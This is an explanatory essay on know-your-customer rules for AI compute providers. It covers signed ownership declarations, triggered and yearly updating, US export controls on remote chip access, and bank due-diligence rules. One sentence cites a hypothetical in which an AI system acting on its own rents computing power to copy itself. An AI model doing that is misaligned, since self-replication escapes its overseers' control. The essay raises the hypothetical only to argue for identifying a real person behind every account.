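# Know-your-customer rules for AI compute providers: signed representations and triggered updating

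## What is a know-your-customer rule for rented AI computing power?

A know-your-customer (KYC) rule legally requires a business to establish who its customers are, and often who owns or controls them, before and during service. Banks developed the practice. Governments and researchers have since worked on applying it to compute providers, the companies that rent out the computing power developers use to train and run artificial intelligence (AI) models. These providers range from large clouds, such as Amazon Web Services and Microsoft Azure, to specialised data-centre operators with very few customers.

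A know-your-customer rule can require much or little of a provider. Under the least demanding version, the provider accepts the customer's signed statement about who it is and who owns or controls it, and reviews that statement only when something casts doubt on it. Whether that is enough depends on how the rental business works and what a government wants to find out.

### How computing power is rented

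Most AI developers rent computing power because building their own data centres is too expensive. Developers train and run advanced models in data centres that hold tens of thousands of specialised chips. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) attribute the rental market to the upfront cost of these data centres and to economies of scale. Some leading AI companies run their own data centres or have an exclusive partnership with a large cloud provider. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, estimate that the computation used for training has grown by a factor of 55 million since 2010.

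US regulators call rented computing power infrastructure as a service, or IaaS. *Executive Order 13984* (2021) defines it as a service that gives the customer processing, storage or networks on which it can run software it chooses, including the operating system, while the provider keeps the hardware. The provider may split one physical machine among several customers as virtual servers, or give one customer a whole machine (a "bare-metal" server). The definition includes free trials. A person who types questions into a finished chatbot is not renting computing power in this sense. Heim and colleagues also exclude companies that only offer ready-made models from their definition of a compute provider.

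Several companies usually stand between the chip designer and the end user. Nvidia sells chips to firms that assemble them into servers, and the servers often pass through local distributors, as The Straits Times reported in *Nvidia Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang*. A data-centre operator houses and powers the machines. The compute provider, which may be the same company as the operator, rents out their capacity. Its customer may be a reseller, which rents that capacity on to its own customers. The end user is the one whose software runs on the chips.

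The Japanese provider Datasection shows how long the chain can get. In May 2026, according to w.media's *Japan’s Datasection bets on dominance with GPU supercluster ambitions*, it agreed to pay the manufacturer Compal $325 million for 635 servers containing 5,080 of Nvidia's B300 chips. Almost all of Datasection's income from AI infrastructure, 30.5 billion yen in the financial year to March 2026, came through one intermediary, a Tokyo company called NauNau Japan. Datasection does not name the customer behind NauNau, citing confidentiality, but describes it as one of the world's largest cloud service providers. The Financial Times, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, has named it as the Chinese technology group Tencent. As quoted by Wccftech, the newspaper put the contracts at more than $1.2 billion, for a significant portion of 15,000 Nvidia processors, and called the strategy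 legal at the time.

If that report is right, Tencent is four steps from Nvidia, through Compal, Datasection and then NauNau. Datasection evidently knows more about its end customer than it publishes. But if a provider in the same position recorded only the company paying its invoices, its file would accurately name a Tokyo firm and omit the end customer.

### Why renting escapes controls on chips

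Export controls developed around things that cross borders. When a company rents computing power, the chip stays in a data center in, say, Osaka or Johor, and only data travels. For years, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers US export controls, therefore advised that providing computing capacity fell outside the export regulations. The law firm WilmerHale quotes this earlier advice in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). BIS's reason was that the provider ships no goods, software or technology to the user.

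By the mid-2020s, US rules barred Chinese firms from buying the top AI chips, but companies noticed that renting the same chips by the hour in another country seemed to be legal, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). BIS now maintains that its rules have covered such rentals since 2023. Over the same period, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand rose into the top ten importers of these chips, though the same article says some of the chips were probably headed to China itself rather than used to serve remote customers.

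Renting gives the regulator an advantage, though. Once a chip has left the country, nobody can recall it or control what its owner does with it, but a provider can cut off a rented chip at any moment. The provider also knows how much computing power each customer uses, because it bills by the chip-hour (one chip running for one hour). Egan and Heim therefore argued against a blanket ban on Chinese access to American clouds. They expected a ban to reduce US providers' market share while Chinese firms built their own capacity or went elsewhere. They preferred to have providers identify their customers and to restrict the largest or most worrying uses. Their argument depends on how well providers can identify customers, because a provider has to know whose access to cut.

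### What governments want to know, and why

The idea entered US policy on 19 January 2021, the last full day of Donald Trump's first term, when he signed Executive Order 13984. The order was aimed at foreign hackers and had nothing to do with AI, which its text never mentions. The hackers were renting American servers, attacking from them, then moving to new ones and destroying the evidence before US investigators could obtain records through legal process. Foreign resellers made the hackers even harder to trace. Robert O'Brien, then the national security adviser, called this a "longstanding, critical, security loophole" in his statement on the order (O'Brien, 2021). *A Final Trump EO Would Regulate Cloud, Software and Remote Computing Services*, by the law firm Wiley, already described the planned duties as "know your customer" requirements.

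Trump gave the Secretary of Commerce 180 days to propose regulations under which US providers would verify the identity of any foreign person who opens or maintains an account. The minimum record in the Federal Register text is fairly detailed:

- the customer's name, national identification number and address;
- the means and source of payment, down to card numbers and virtual-currency wallets;
- the email address and telephone contact details used to verify identity;
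- the internet addresses from which anyone uses or administers the account, with the date and time of each access.

The access log was for "ongoing verification" of who holds the account, so checks were meant to continue after the account was opened. The order also let the Secretary exempt providers or types of account, and propose restrictions on accounts, including reseller accounts, for particular foreign persons or whole jurisdictions. The list does not mention shareholders or a parent company. That gap is tolerable for catching hackers, since an investigator mostly wants to connect an attack to a person, a payment and a place. The order placed no duty on providers by itself, and the Commerce Department did not publish a proposed rule until 2024.

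Export control requires different information. BIS (2026) issued its rule on remote access in November 2026 to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round chip restrictions. The rule took effect on 19 November, as the law firm Morrison Foerster noted in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The relevant facts are where the customer and its ultimate parent company have their headquarters, even if the customer is a respectable business with a valid registration and a good credit record.

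Some researchers propose a third use for these rules, which is to show governments who is training very large models. Training at that scale takes so much computing power that few developers can do it without a provider noticing. Heim and colleagues compare a provider to an airline, which keeps passenger records, checks identities and can refuse boarding. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023 served part of this purpose by calling for providers to report foreign customers who trained highly capable models. Trump revoked it in January 2025. Nationality matters less for this purpose than quantity and use, and Heim and colleagues wanted to extend the records to domestic customers. Egan and Heim give an unusual reason to require a real legal person behind every account: an AI system acting on its own might otherwise rent computing power to copy itself.

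These purposes require different information about the customer. A passport scan and a card number may help police find a hacker but may not show an export-control officer that the customer has a parent company in Shenzhen. A complete ownership chart would show the parent company, but not whether the customer is training a large model or rendering films.

### Who signs, who owns, who directs, who uses

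A freelance programmer who rents one server for her own website signs the contract, owns the business, makes the decisions and uses the machine. In a company, different people fill these four roles, so a rule that covers only one role may miss the people in the others.

A *signed representation* is a customer's statement about its identity, owners, controllers or intended use, signed by a director or manager. For example, the finance director of a Singapore company might sign a declaration that no Chinese company holds its shares. The provider would not yet have *verification*, which means checking the statement against evidence beyond the customer's own word. It could partly verify the declaration by ordering the company's shareholder record directly from the Singapore register.

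There are two common ways to identify a company's owner, and they can give different answers. A *beneficial owner* is a natural person who ultimately owns or controls the company, though the exact test differs between laws. A woman who owns a holding company that in turn owns the customer is the customer's beneficial owner, even if her name is not on the account. The *ultimate parent* is the company at the top of the chain of ownership. If a data firm in Kuala Lumpur belongs to a Singapore company, which belongs to a group in Beijing, the Beijing group is its ultimate parent. The ultimate parent matters for US chip controls. BIS confirmed in guidance of 31 May 2026, which Mondaq summarises, that its licence requirement covers subsidiaries of companies headquartered in China even when the subsidiaries operate elsewhere. A listed group with thousands of small shareholders can be an ultimate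 parent without any one person owning enough of it to count as a beneficial owner, so a form that asks only for the names of individuals can miss a parent company that is relevant to export controls.

A *controller* is a person or company that can direct the customer's decisions, with or without owning shares. Controllers are harder to identify from outside than shareholders. For example, a lender whose loan agreement lets it appoint most of the board is a controller, but it will not appear in a list of shareholders.

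The users of the chips can change from one day to the next even if the customer company stays the same. For example, a reseller may take on a new client, or a research firm may lend its login to a partner. The customer may also drop the plan recorded in its statement of intended use.

All of these facts can become outdated, so a rule also has to specify when the provider checks them again. Under *triggered updating*, the provider updates a customer's record only when it detects an event suggesting that the record may be wrong. For example, a compliance officer reads in the newspaper that a customer has a new owner and asks for a new declaration. Under *periodic recertification*, the provider instead asks every customer for a new declaration at fixed intervals, such as once a year, whether or not it has detected a change. With triggered updating, the sale of a company doesn't prompt an update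 until someone at the provider learns of it.

### An invented example

In a hypothetical case, a company registered in Singapore rents 1,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips in a Japanese data centre for two years. Its director signs a true statement that no Chinese company owns or controls it. In the eighth month, a company headquartered in China buys the Singapore company.

The November 2026 rule applies above 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), the US regulatory measure of a chip's computing power, summed over all the chips in question. That equals about 750 H100s, according to a TechCrunch calculation reported in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). At that rate, the invented customer rents about 16 million units, which is above the threshold.

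| | On the day of signing | After the sale in month eight |
|---|---|---|
| Who signs | A director of the Singapore company | Nobody signs anything new; the old signature stays on file |
| Who owns | No Chinese company | A company headquartered in China |
| Who directs | The Singapore company's own management | The buyer, if it uses the rights that come with its shares |
| Who uses | The company's own engineers | Perhaps the same engineers, perhaps the buyer's |

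Nobody has lied to the provider. The customer has the same name, Singapore registration and login, and may well still pay from the same bank account. The chips have not moved. But US export controls now treat the customer as a restricted company, meaning one that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The contract has 16 months left, or about 11.7 million chip-hours for 1,000 chips running around the clock, and the provider's only document about ownership describes the previous owners.

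## How does a rule based on signed statements and triggered updates work, and where can it fail?

The provider in the invented example did everything the lightest kind of know-your-customer rule would require, but its file still went out of date. The provider learns something for itself at some steps of such a rule, but at others it has only the customer's word.

### From the form to the closed account

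The customer first fills out a form with its legal name, registration number and address. It also names its owners, its ultimate parent and anyone else who can direct its decisions, and describes what it wants the chips for. A director then signs the form. For the very largest users of computing power, Egan and Heim proposed a longer list that included proof of incorporation, the names of all board members, and every beneficial owner's birth date, nationality and home address. They also wanted providers to check the answers against government registries, which the light design does not require. The cloud rule that the Commerce Department proposed in January 2024 was stricter than the light design. It would have required providers and their foreign resellers to verify the identities of foreign customers and their beneficial owners, according to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Issues Notice of Proposed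 Rulemaking* (2024).

Next, the provider uses software to search government lists of restricted parties for the names on the customer's form, which takes seconds. One of these is the Entity List, BIS's list of foreign companies and organisations that need a licence to receive controlled US goods. This search is the only check at account opening that uses a source independent of the customer, but if the customer leaves its parent company off the form, the provider never searches for the parent.

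A complete form can pass the search too. The US government's combined search tool, the Consolidated Screening List, does not show unlisted companies that are at least half owned by listed ones. Mondaq's *Department Of Commerce Publishes Interim Final Rule Implementing 'Affiliate' Rule* (2025) pointed this out when BIS extended its restrictions to such companies in September 2025. Exporters then had to resolve any unclear ownership or apply for a licence, according to the law firm Foley Hoag's *Understanding BIS's Affiliates Rule And Compliance Implications* (2025). Six weeks later BIS suspended the extended restrictions until 9 November 2026, according to a notice in the Federal Register (2025). The buyer in the invented example could pass even more easily, because a company can be headquartered in China without appearing on any list.

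If no name matches, the provider opens the account. An order for 1,000 H100s over two years is worth about $35 million at an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, and Egan and Heim note that customers usually have to negotiate orders of that size with a sales team. So someone at the provider has probably spent weeks talking to the customer, and may know things about it that the form doesn't record.

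The customer also promises to report any change in its answers, say within 30 days. This is meant to keep the file current at no cost to the provider. After the sale in month eight, though, the company has a new owner, who risks losing the chips if the company reports the change. The director who signed may have left, and his replacements may not know that the promise exists.

If the customer reports no changes, the provider doesn't review it again until there is a trigger, such as an order much larger than the customer's stated project needs. A careful reviewer would then order a new shareholder record, ask who appoints the board and compare the answers with the old form. A hurried reviewer would email the customer a new declaration, and the provider would get only a second signature. BIS already expects more than this from companies that export controlled chips. *Near-Term Verification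 Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) explains that under BIS guidance, a red flag creates a duty to inquire, and an exporter may not "self-blind" by avoiding relevant information.

After the review, the provider clears the customer, suspends the account while it waits for answers, or closes it. Suspension works well for rented chips because the provider can restore access in minutes if the customer is eligible. But a customer that one provider refuses can still split its computing among several others or move it to another jurisdiction, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), and each new provider starts without the information the earlier one collected. Egan and Heim want providers to share information about such customers. They mention private set intersection, a cryptographic technique that lets two companies find the customers they have in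 common without revealing the rest of their lists. They also warn that US antitrust law may limit what competitors can tell each other.

More demanding designs rely less on the customer's word. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes one that would tie every record of computing use to a verified identity and have regulators inspect the providers' files, usage logs and system settings. This would cost far more to run and give the provider and the regulator much more information about what customers do.

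### What the signature adds

A signature connects a statement to a person and a date. If the statement turns out to be false, the provider knows whom to ask, and the customer will struggle to blame a misunderstanding with the sales team. The signature can also make it easier to end the contract. Suppose a customer signs a statement denying Chinese ownership, and the contract lets the provider terminate if that statement was false. The provider then has to prove only that a Chinese group owned the shares on the day of signing, not what anyone ran on the chips, which would be much harder to prove. Prosecutors can also use the signed form in a fraud case, although they would normally have to show that the signer knew the statement was false.

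Having to sign also makes some people check their answers. A director who has never thought about the company's ultimate parent, for example, has to find out what it is. Some barred applicants will presumably go elsewhere rather than sign a false statement. How many would do so is unknown, and probably depends on whether the signer lives where a court can reach them.

After a customer signs, the provider still doesn't know whether the statement is true. A dishonest company with a Chinese owner can sign that it has none, and its form will look identical to an honest company's. The signature is evidence only to the extent that barred applicants are less willing to sign than other applicants.

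Someone willing to commit elaborate fraud to get AI chips is unlikely to hesitate to sign a false declaration of ownership. In 2026 US prosecutors charged three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. As Avellar and Grunewald describe the indictment, the conspirators replaced servers already sent to China with non-working replicas that carried the manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during an inspection. These are allegations, and they concern smuggled chips rather than rented ones.

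Avellar and Grunewald also make a good argument that an inexpensive check can be worth having even if people can evade it, as long as it makes evasion harder. Requiring a signature makes evasion slightly harder because the barred company now needs a director who will risk a fraud charge, or a front company whose director doesn't know the truth.

A signed statement can fail in three ways: it can be false when the customer signs it, it can become outdated, or it can remain true about the customer but omit someone else who uses the chips.

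### False when signed

Suppose the Singapore company in the example already belonged to the Chinese group, through a holding company, when it applied for an account, and its director signed the statement anyway. The list search finds nothing, and the provider opens the account. The promise to report changes doesn't help, because nothing changes. Triggers may not help much either, because the customer's payments and logins have followed the same pattern since the account opened, and the provider has no earlier, legitimate activity to compare them with.

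A calculation with assumed numbers shows how much the signature can help here. Say that 1,000 companies apply and that ten of them, or 1%, are barred. If all ten sign falsely and the list search misses them, the provider ends up with 1,000 accounts, ten of which it should have refused. The risk is still 1%. If five of the ten refuse to sign and give up, five barred customers remain among 995, or about 0.5%. In general, if a share *p* of applicants is barred and a share *r* of those refuse to sign, the barred share of accounts is

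*p*(1 − *r*) / (1 − *pr*).

The signature lowers the risk only by deterring barred applicants, and *r* is the share it deters. Verification can catch those who sign anyway. If the provider also ordered shareholder records and caught three of the five false signers, two barred customers would remain among 992, or about 0.2%.

These figures count companies, but a government that wants to control access to computing power cares more about chips. The applicants who give up are probably the ones who wanted the chips least. If the ten barred companies wanted 5,000 chips in total and the five that signed wanted 4,500 of them, the signature requirement would have kept out half of the barred companies but only a tenth of their demand.

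Some false statements are honest mistakes. The director of a small subsidiary may know its immediate parent but not the company three levels up. Another director may take "control" to mean a majority of the shares, and so leave out a lender that picks most of the board. A form with clear definitions would prevent some of these errors at almost no cost, but it would do little about deliberate concealment. Egan and Heim expected hostile customers to keep hiding behind shell companies even as more countries required companies to disclose their owners. They suggested that a government team could investigate some customers itself, since few need computing power on this scale.

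### True when signed, then out of date

In the original version of the example, the director told the truth and the sale then made his statement false, so a better check on the first day would have made no difference. Avellar and Grunewald discuss enhanced customer checks, in which an exporter uses specialised software to search corporate filings for hidden links to restricted companies. They consider these checks useful for screening buyers before an export, but say the checks can't serve as ongoing monitoring.

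The legal status of a customer's access can change in the same way. Under the November 2026 rule, chips already in a foreign data centre can come to need US authorisation when the use of their capacity changes, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The article therefore advises suppliers to consider whether they could detect such a change after delivery.

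A second calculation gives an idea of how quickly the files go bad. Take a group of customers who are all eligible on the first day. They become barred at a rate of *L* a year, because a restricted company buys them or because they move their headquarters. After *t* years, a share exp(−*Lt*) of the group is still eligible, and the rest, 1 − exp(−*Lt*), has become barred. The provider detects a share *q* of these changes at once and closes the accounts. The share of the original group that is barred and undetected is therefore

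(1 − *q*)(1 − exp(−*Lt*)).

Suppose customers become barred at a rate of 5% a year (*L*), the provider catches 20% of them (*q*), and three years pass (*t*). Of 1,000 customers, 139 become barred and the provider catches 28. The other 111, about 11% of the original group, still have their accounts, and each has a form on file that was true when signed.

A rate of 5% a year is an assumption, and probably a high one for a typical provider. But even at 0.5% a year, the undetected share reaches 1% after about two and a half years, which is as many barred customers as in the first calculation when every barred applicant lied. A provider that worries only about false statements at signup could end up with just as many barred customers who told the truth and later changed owners.

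### What a yearly form would add

Periodic recertification is the obvious remedy. In the example, the provider would send the Singapore company a new form at the end of month 12, four months after the sale. If the new management answered truthfully, the Chinese buyer would get about 2.9 million chip-hours before the provider learned of the sale, instead of all 11.7 million left on the contract. The buyer would have got only about 0.7 million if the company had kept its promise to report the sale within 30 days. If the new management lied on the form, the provider would have a second signed statement, but the buyer would still get all 11.7 million.

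So the yearly form works on customers who forgot to report a change and would correct the record if someone asked. It doesn't work on deceivers, who sign again. Let *h* be the share of undetected changes that belong to forgetful customers. Just after a yearly round, the undetected share of the original group falls to

(1 − *q*)(1 − *h*)(1 − exp(−*Lt*)).

If half of the undetected customers have forgotten to report a change and the rest are lying, 5.6% of the original group is barred and undetected after the third yearly form, compared with 11.1% without yearly forms. Just before the third form, the share is 7.3%, because a year of forgotten changes has built up. Sending the form every six months would reduce that build-up but not the 5.6%, because those customers are all lying.

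The table keeps the other assumptions fixed and varies *q*, the share of changes that the provider's triggers detect.

| Share of changes detected at once (*q*) | Barred and undetected after three years, triggers only | The same, just after the third yearly form |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 13.9% | 7.0% |
| 20% | 11.1% | 5.6% |
| 50% | 7.0% | 3.5% |
| 80% | 2.8% | 1.4% |

Triggered updating without working triggers is the same as never updating. If the triggers detect 80% of changes, it does better than a yearly form combined with triggers that detect half. A provider has little influence over how often its customers change hands, so the design's success depends mostly on *q*, the share of changes the triggers detect.

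Two of the assumptions behind the table make triggers look more effective than they would be in practice. The first is that detection is immediate. If the provider detects 80% of changes but always takes six months, another 17 customers in every 1,000 are barred and still connected at the three-year mark, which raises the undetected share from 2.8% to about 4.5%. The second is that triggers catch forgetful customers and deceivers equally often, even though deceivers try to hide the change. If triggers caught 30% of forgetful customers and 10% of deceivers, with equal numbers of each, the average would still be 20%, but 6.3% of the group would remain after the third yearly form instead of 5.6%.

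Some kinds of change are also much easier to detect than others, which an average doesn't show. When BIS adds a company to the Entity List, the provider can repeat its list search the same day and find every customer with that name. But the provider may learn that one private company has quietly bought another only if someone orders a new shareholder record, and under triggered updating nobody orders one without a reason. A provider could therefore report a high *q* because most of the changes it caught were list changes, and still miss nearly every acquisition.

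Yearly forms do take more work. In the example with *q* at 20%, the provider would send nearly 3,000 forms to 1,000 customers over three years and get about 56 corrections. Most of the work would fall on customers whose owners never changed. People who receive the same form every year may also start signing it without reading, which would make customers who forgot to report a change as hard to find as those who lie.

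In return, the provider never holds a statement more than a year old, and the new management has to sign one. If the buyer's own director signs a false statement in month 12, he can't say later that nobody asked him. His signature makes a fraud charge or a termination easier to support, but it doesn't reveal the lie. To detect deception, the provider needs triggers that don't depend on the customer and a review that does more than ask the customer again. Egan and Heim note that US banking law requires banks to monitor accounts continuously as well as identify their owners.

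### True of the customer, silent about the user

In the final version of the example, nobody buys the Singapore company. Its engineers use 200 of the 1,000 chips, and in month three it rents the other 800 to a company in Shenzhen. Its statement that no Chinese company owns or controls it remains true throughout. The 800 chips have about 12.7 million units of total processing performance, which is still above the threshold in the November 2026 rule.

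Neither calculation counts this customer, because both define a barred customer by its owners or headquarters. The customer would give the same true answer on a yearly form each time, so the form doesn't help. Verification doesn't help either if the provider checks only what the customer stated, because the Singapore register would match those statements.

Instead of renting the chips on, the company could keep all 1,000 and use them to train a model for the Shenzhen company, which would never need a login. The November 2026 rule also covers customers that train or supply models for companies in restricted countries, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). One of the compliance questions in Legal 500's *Why BIS’s New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) is who ultimately benefits from the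 computing, as distinct from who signed the contract. But existing long-term contracts may not entitle data-centre operators to the information they now need about their customers' customers, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026).

A better form would require the customer to state whether anyone else will use the chips and for whom it will do its work. A reseller would have to put the same questions to its own customers and pass the answers back. Under the new US rule, chip sellers are similarly expected to obtain a foreign data centre's checks on its own customers, according to the National Law Review. But an answer can go wrong at each company in the chain. If three intermediaries each pass on a correct answer nine times out of ten, independently of one another, the provider gets a correct answer only 73% of the time.

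The provider will also find it harder to check how a customer uses the chips than who owns the customer. It can compare a statement about ownership with a company register, but no register records what a customer runs on its chips. Egan and Heim point out that cloud companies compete on privacy. Some sell "confidential computing", which makes it technically impossible for them to look at the customer's data. The provider could instead compare the declared use with the customer's ordinary line of business, but Avellar and Grunewald rate this method's effectiveness as low. It would not stop the Singapore company, which could register as a cloud reseller and declare that it wants the chips for cloud services.

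## How do banks use signed statements, and what do they add?

US banks also accept a company's own statement of who owns it, and that statement makes up most of the bank's file on the company's ownership when the account is opened. Banks do, however, monitor their customers more closely than the lightest design for compute would require.

### Two tests and a certificate

The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the Treasury bureau that administers US rules against money laundering, set the current requirements in *Customer Due Diligence Requirements for Financial Institutions* (2016). Banks had until May 2018 to comply. Before then, they did not have to know who owned or controlled their corporate customers. The rule also covers securities brokers, mutual funds and futures brokers.

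The legal text, 31 CFR 1010.230 (eCFR, *Beneficial ownership requirements for legal entity customers*), has an ownership test and a control test. Under the ownership test, the customer names every individual who directly or indirectly holds 25% or more of its equity, at most four people. Under the control test, the customer names one individual with significant responsibility for running it, such as the chief executive or treasurer.

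Both tests leave gaps. Under the ownership test, if five investors each own 20% of the invented Singapore company, its form lists no owners, even if all five live in Shenzhen. Naming one senior manager satisfies the control test, even when a lender or parent company appoints the board and tells that manager what to do.

The form can also omit a large parent. Companies whose shares are registered with the US securities regulator do not have to name their owners, presumably because they already publish a lot about themselves. Their subsidiaries do not have to name anyone behind the parent's stake either. Alibaba, the Chinese technology group, has shares listed in New York, so a Singapore subsidiary that it wholly owned could leave the ownership part of the form blank. This exclusion probably matters little in a search for anonymous criminals, but it would matter much more under chip controls.

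The person opening the account certifies that the answers are accurate "to the best of the individual's knowledge". Some commenters wanted a stricter standard, notarisation or approval by the customer's board. FinCEN refused, arguing that these would slow account opening without enough benefit. It accepted that the signer might have no first-hand knowledge of indirect owners and would have to rely on colleagues. A compute provider that copied this wording would find it hard to blame a director who made an honest mistake about the customer's ultimate parent.

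The bank may then rely on the answers unless it has "knowledge of facts that would reasonably call into question the reliability" of them. It has no general duty to search company registers for such facts.

### Checking a passport instead of a shareholding

Banks do have to verify the identity of the owners a customer names. If the Singapore company names a Ms Lim as its 60% owner, the bank has to confirm that she exists and is who she claims to be, usually from a passport or another identity document. It does not have to confirm that she owns 60% of the company. A photocopy of the document is enough, and the bank can finish the check within a reasonable time after opening the account.

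FinCEN defended this choice in 2016 by pointing out that the customer was generally a bank's only source of ownership information. National Law Review's *FinCEN’s Proposed CDD Rule* reports that FinCEN repeated the distinction between identity and ownership when it proposed changes to the rule in November 2026. Crowell & Moring's *FinCEN Proposes Changes to the Customer Due Diligence (CDD) Rule* (2026) says the proposal would let a bank get ownership details from a third party but still require the customer's certification.

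A passport check catches an invented owner but not an actual person who lends her name to the real owner. Law enforcement officials told FinCEN that even false ownership information helps them, since it can demonstrate unlawful intent and lead them to accomplices. That helps after a crime but does less to keep a barred company from getting access to chips in the first place.

### The US ownership register

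Congress tried to create the missing source of ownership information with the Corporate Transparency Act of 2021, which required companies to report their owners to FinCEN. Reporting began in January 2024, but in March 2025 FinCEN exempted every company formed in the United States. *Beneficial Ownership Information Reporting Requirement Revision and Deadline Extension* (2025) justified the exemption by citing the burden on small businesses, most of which are legitimate. FinCEN had earlier estimated that the first year's initial reports would cost companies $21.7 billion in labour.

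FinCEN made the exemption permanent in August 2026 and announced that it would delete the data US persons had already filed. Companies formed abroad now have to report only if they register to do business in a US state, and they have to report only their non-US owners, as Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements for U.S. Companies* (2026) explains. Foley Hoag's *FinCEN Finalizes Rule Eliminating Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements For U.S. Companies* (2026) notes that a foreign owner may be able to avoid reporting by forming a US company.

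The Act remains in force, so a later administration could restore the reports, according to National Law Review's *Corporate Transparency Act Update*. Until then, banks will keep relying on their own checks, as National Law Review's *FinCEN Finalizes Corporate Transparency Act Rollback* (2026) notes. Compute providers have lost less, because Congress gave access to the register to government agencies and financial institutions but not to cloud companies. A provider whose customer is a Delaware company has to ask the customer who owns it, or pay someone to find out.

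### When the bank has to ask again

A bank updates a customer's file when its normal monitoring turns up something relevant to the customer's risk, such as an unexplained jump in activity or a sign that the owners may have changed. It does not have to renew ownership information on a schedule. In the 2016 preamble, FinCEN called the updating requirement "event-driven". The requirement applies to existing customers as well as new ones.

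Until 2026 the rule also had something close to a routine check. A bank had to identify and verify the owners each time a company opened another account, even if it had opened one the week before. Banks complained that large companies often open several accounts on the same day. FinCEN removed the requirement in February 2026 with *Exceptive Relief from Requirement to Identify and Verify Beneficial Owners* (2026). A bank now needs to identify and verify owners on three occasions:

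- when the company opens its first account at the bank;
- when the bank learns facts that cast reasonable doubt on the old information;
- when the bank's own procedures for reviewing customers, based on risk, call for it.

On the third occasion, the bank can keep the old information if the customer confirms that it is still correct. The customer can do this by telephone, as long as the bank records the answer. FinCEN conceded that repeating the check at each new account might produce useful information, but thought the requirement no longer fitted its risk-based approach. Banks may still repeat the check for every new account.

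In November 2026, FinCEN proposed making the relief permanent. The FDIC (2026), which insures bank deposits and supervises many banks, welcomed the proposal, and the public can comment until 19 January 2027. For ownership information, then, US banks now work under rules very close to triggered updating of signed representations. The main difference from the lightest design for compute providers is that banks must also monitor what their customers do.

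### From a payment to an updated file

When a bank opens an account, it works out what the customer will normally do. FinCEN calls this a customer risk profile. It can be as simple as the type of business and the type of account. Later, software or staff look for transactions that don't fit the profile.

Suppose the invented Singapore company also has an account at a US bank. For eight months it receives about $3 million a month from clients and pays salaries and its compute bill. Then a Chinese group buys the company, and two weeks later the new management sends the entire balance to a man the bank has never heard of. FinCEN used an unexpected transfer like this as its example of how a payment could reveal a new owner.

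The bank's software flags the transfer because it empties the account. An analyst reads the file, finds no explanation and calls the company, whose new finance director says the payment was part of the sale. The bank now knows its ownership certificate is out of date. It has to get the names of the new beneficial owners, check their identity documents and search for them on the sanctions lists.

The analyst also has to decide whether the payment itself is suspicious. If it has no apparent lawful purpose, or is not one this customer would normally make, the bank may have to file a suspicious activity report with FinCEN. The bank generally has 30 days from detecting the facts to file, or 60 if it can't identify a suspect, and it must not tell the customer about the report. It may keep the account open while investigators trace the money.

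Finally, the analyst closes the alert and files the new certificate. The bank must keep the identifying information for five years after the account closes. It must keep its notes on how it verified the owners for five years after writing them. An investigator can therefore see what the company claimed before and after the sale.

Even so, the new certificate may not mention China. If no individual owns 25% of the Chinese group, the company only has to name a manager. The analyst's notes would contain the Chinese buyer's name only because she asked about the payment.

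The example also depends on the buyer doing something odd with the money. If the buyer had left the balance alone and kept paying the same bills, the software would have had nothing to flag. One commenter made this objection in 2016, and FinCEN largely agreed, even though it made the rule event-driven. It thought transaction monitoring was unlikely to reveal a change of ownership, though it might in unusual cases. So *q*, the share of changes that triggers detect in the earlier calculation, may be low for bank customers too.

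Banks have other ways of finding out that a company has been sold. New managers usually have to give the bank a new list of people who can sign for the company, and lenders read their borrowers' accounts every year. Banks probably learn of more sales in these ways than through payment software, though I know of no count.

### Examiners and reports

US examiners also check banks' work, usually visiting every 12 to 18 months. They assess a bank's written procedures on ownership and its overall compliance with the ownership rule, according to the examiners' manual, FFIEC's *Beneficial Ownership Requirements for Legal Entity Customers*. A bank can pass with some false ownership certificates in its files if it collected them properly and had no reason to doubt them.

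FinCEN proposed in April 2026 to define an effective programme as one that a bank both establishes and maintains. Subject to Inquiry's *Old Wine New Bottles* (2026) notes that such a programme can be effective without detecting every illicit transaction. No regulator could reasonably demand a perfect record, but the bank's incentive is to have good procedures on paper and reports produced under them.

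Banks and other financial businesses filed about 4.6 million suspicious activity reports in the 2023 fiscal year, according to FinCEN. Some of these reports are defensive, since a bank risks more by failing to file a necessary report than by filing a needless one. But FinCEN can see reports from different banks together, which no single bank can do. Two weak suspicions from different banks about the same person may be enough for an investigator to open a case.

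Regulators can also punish a bank for a poor compliance programme without proving that any particular customer laundered money. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, made one such order public in May 2026. Financial Services Perspectives' *Bank Secrecy Act* describes it as an action against a savings association in the Northeast for deficiencies in its compliance programme.

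### The European deadlines

The European Union's Regulation 2024/1624 requires banks to update customer information both on a fixed schedule and when they learn of a relevant change. The scheduled updates must happen at least once a year for higher-risk customers, who are subject to enhanced checks, and at least every five years for everyone else. As adopted, the regulation applies from 10 July 2027.

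The table applies each set of rules to the invented customer, which signs a two-year contract and changes hands in month eight.

| Rules | When the bank must look again | When it would learn of the sale |
|---|---|---|
| US, until February 2026 | At each new account, or after a relevant event | When the company opens another account, or if an event reveals the sale |
| US, since February 2026 | After a relevant event, or when the bank's own procedures call for it | Possibly never |
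| EU, ordinary customer | After a relevant event, and at least every five years | Possibly not before the contract ends |
| EU, higher-risk customer | After a relevant event, and at least every year | By month 12, if the company answers truthfully |

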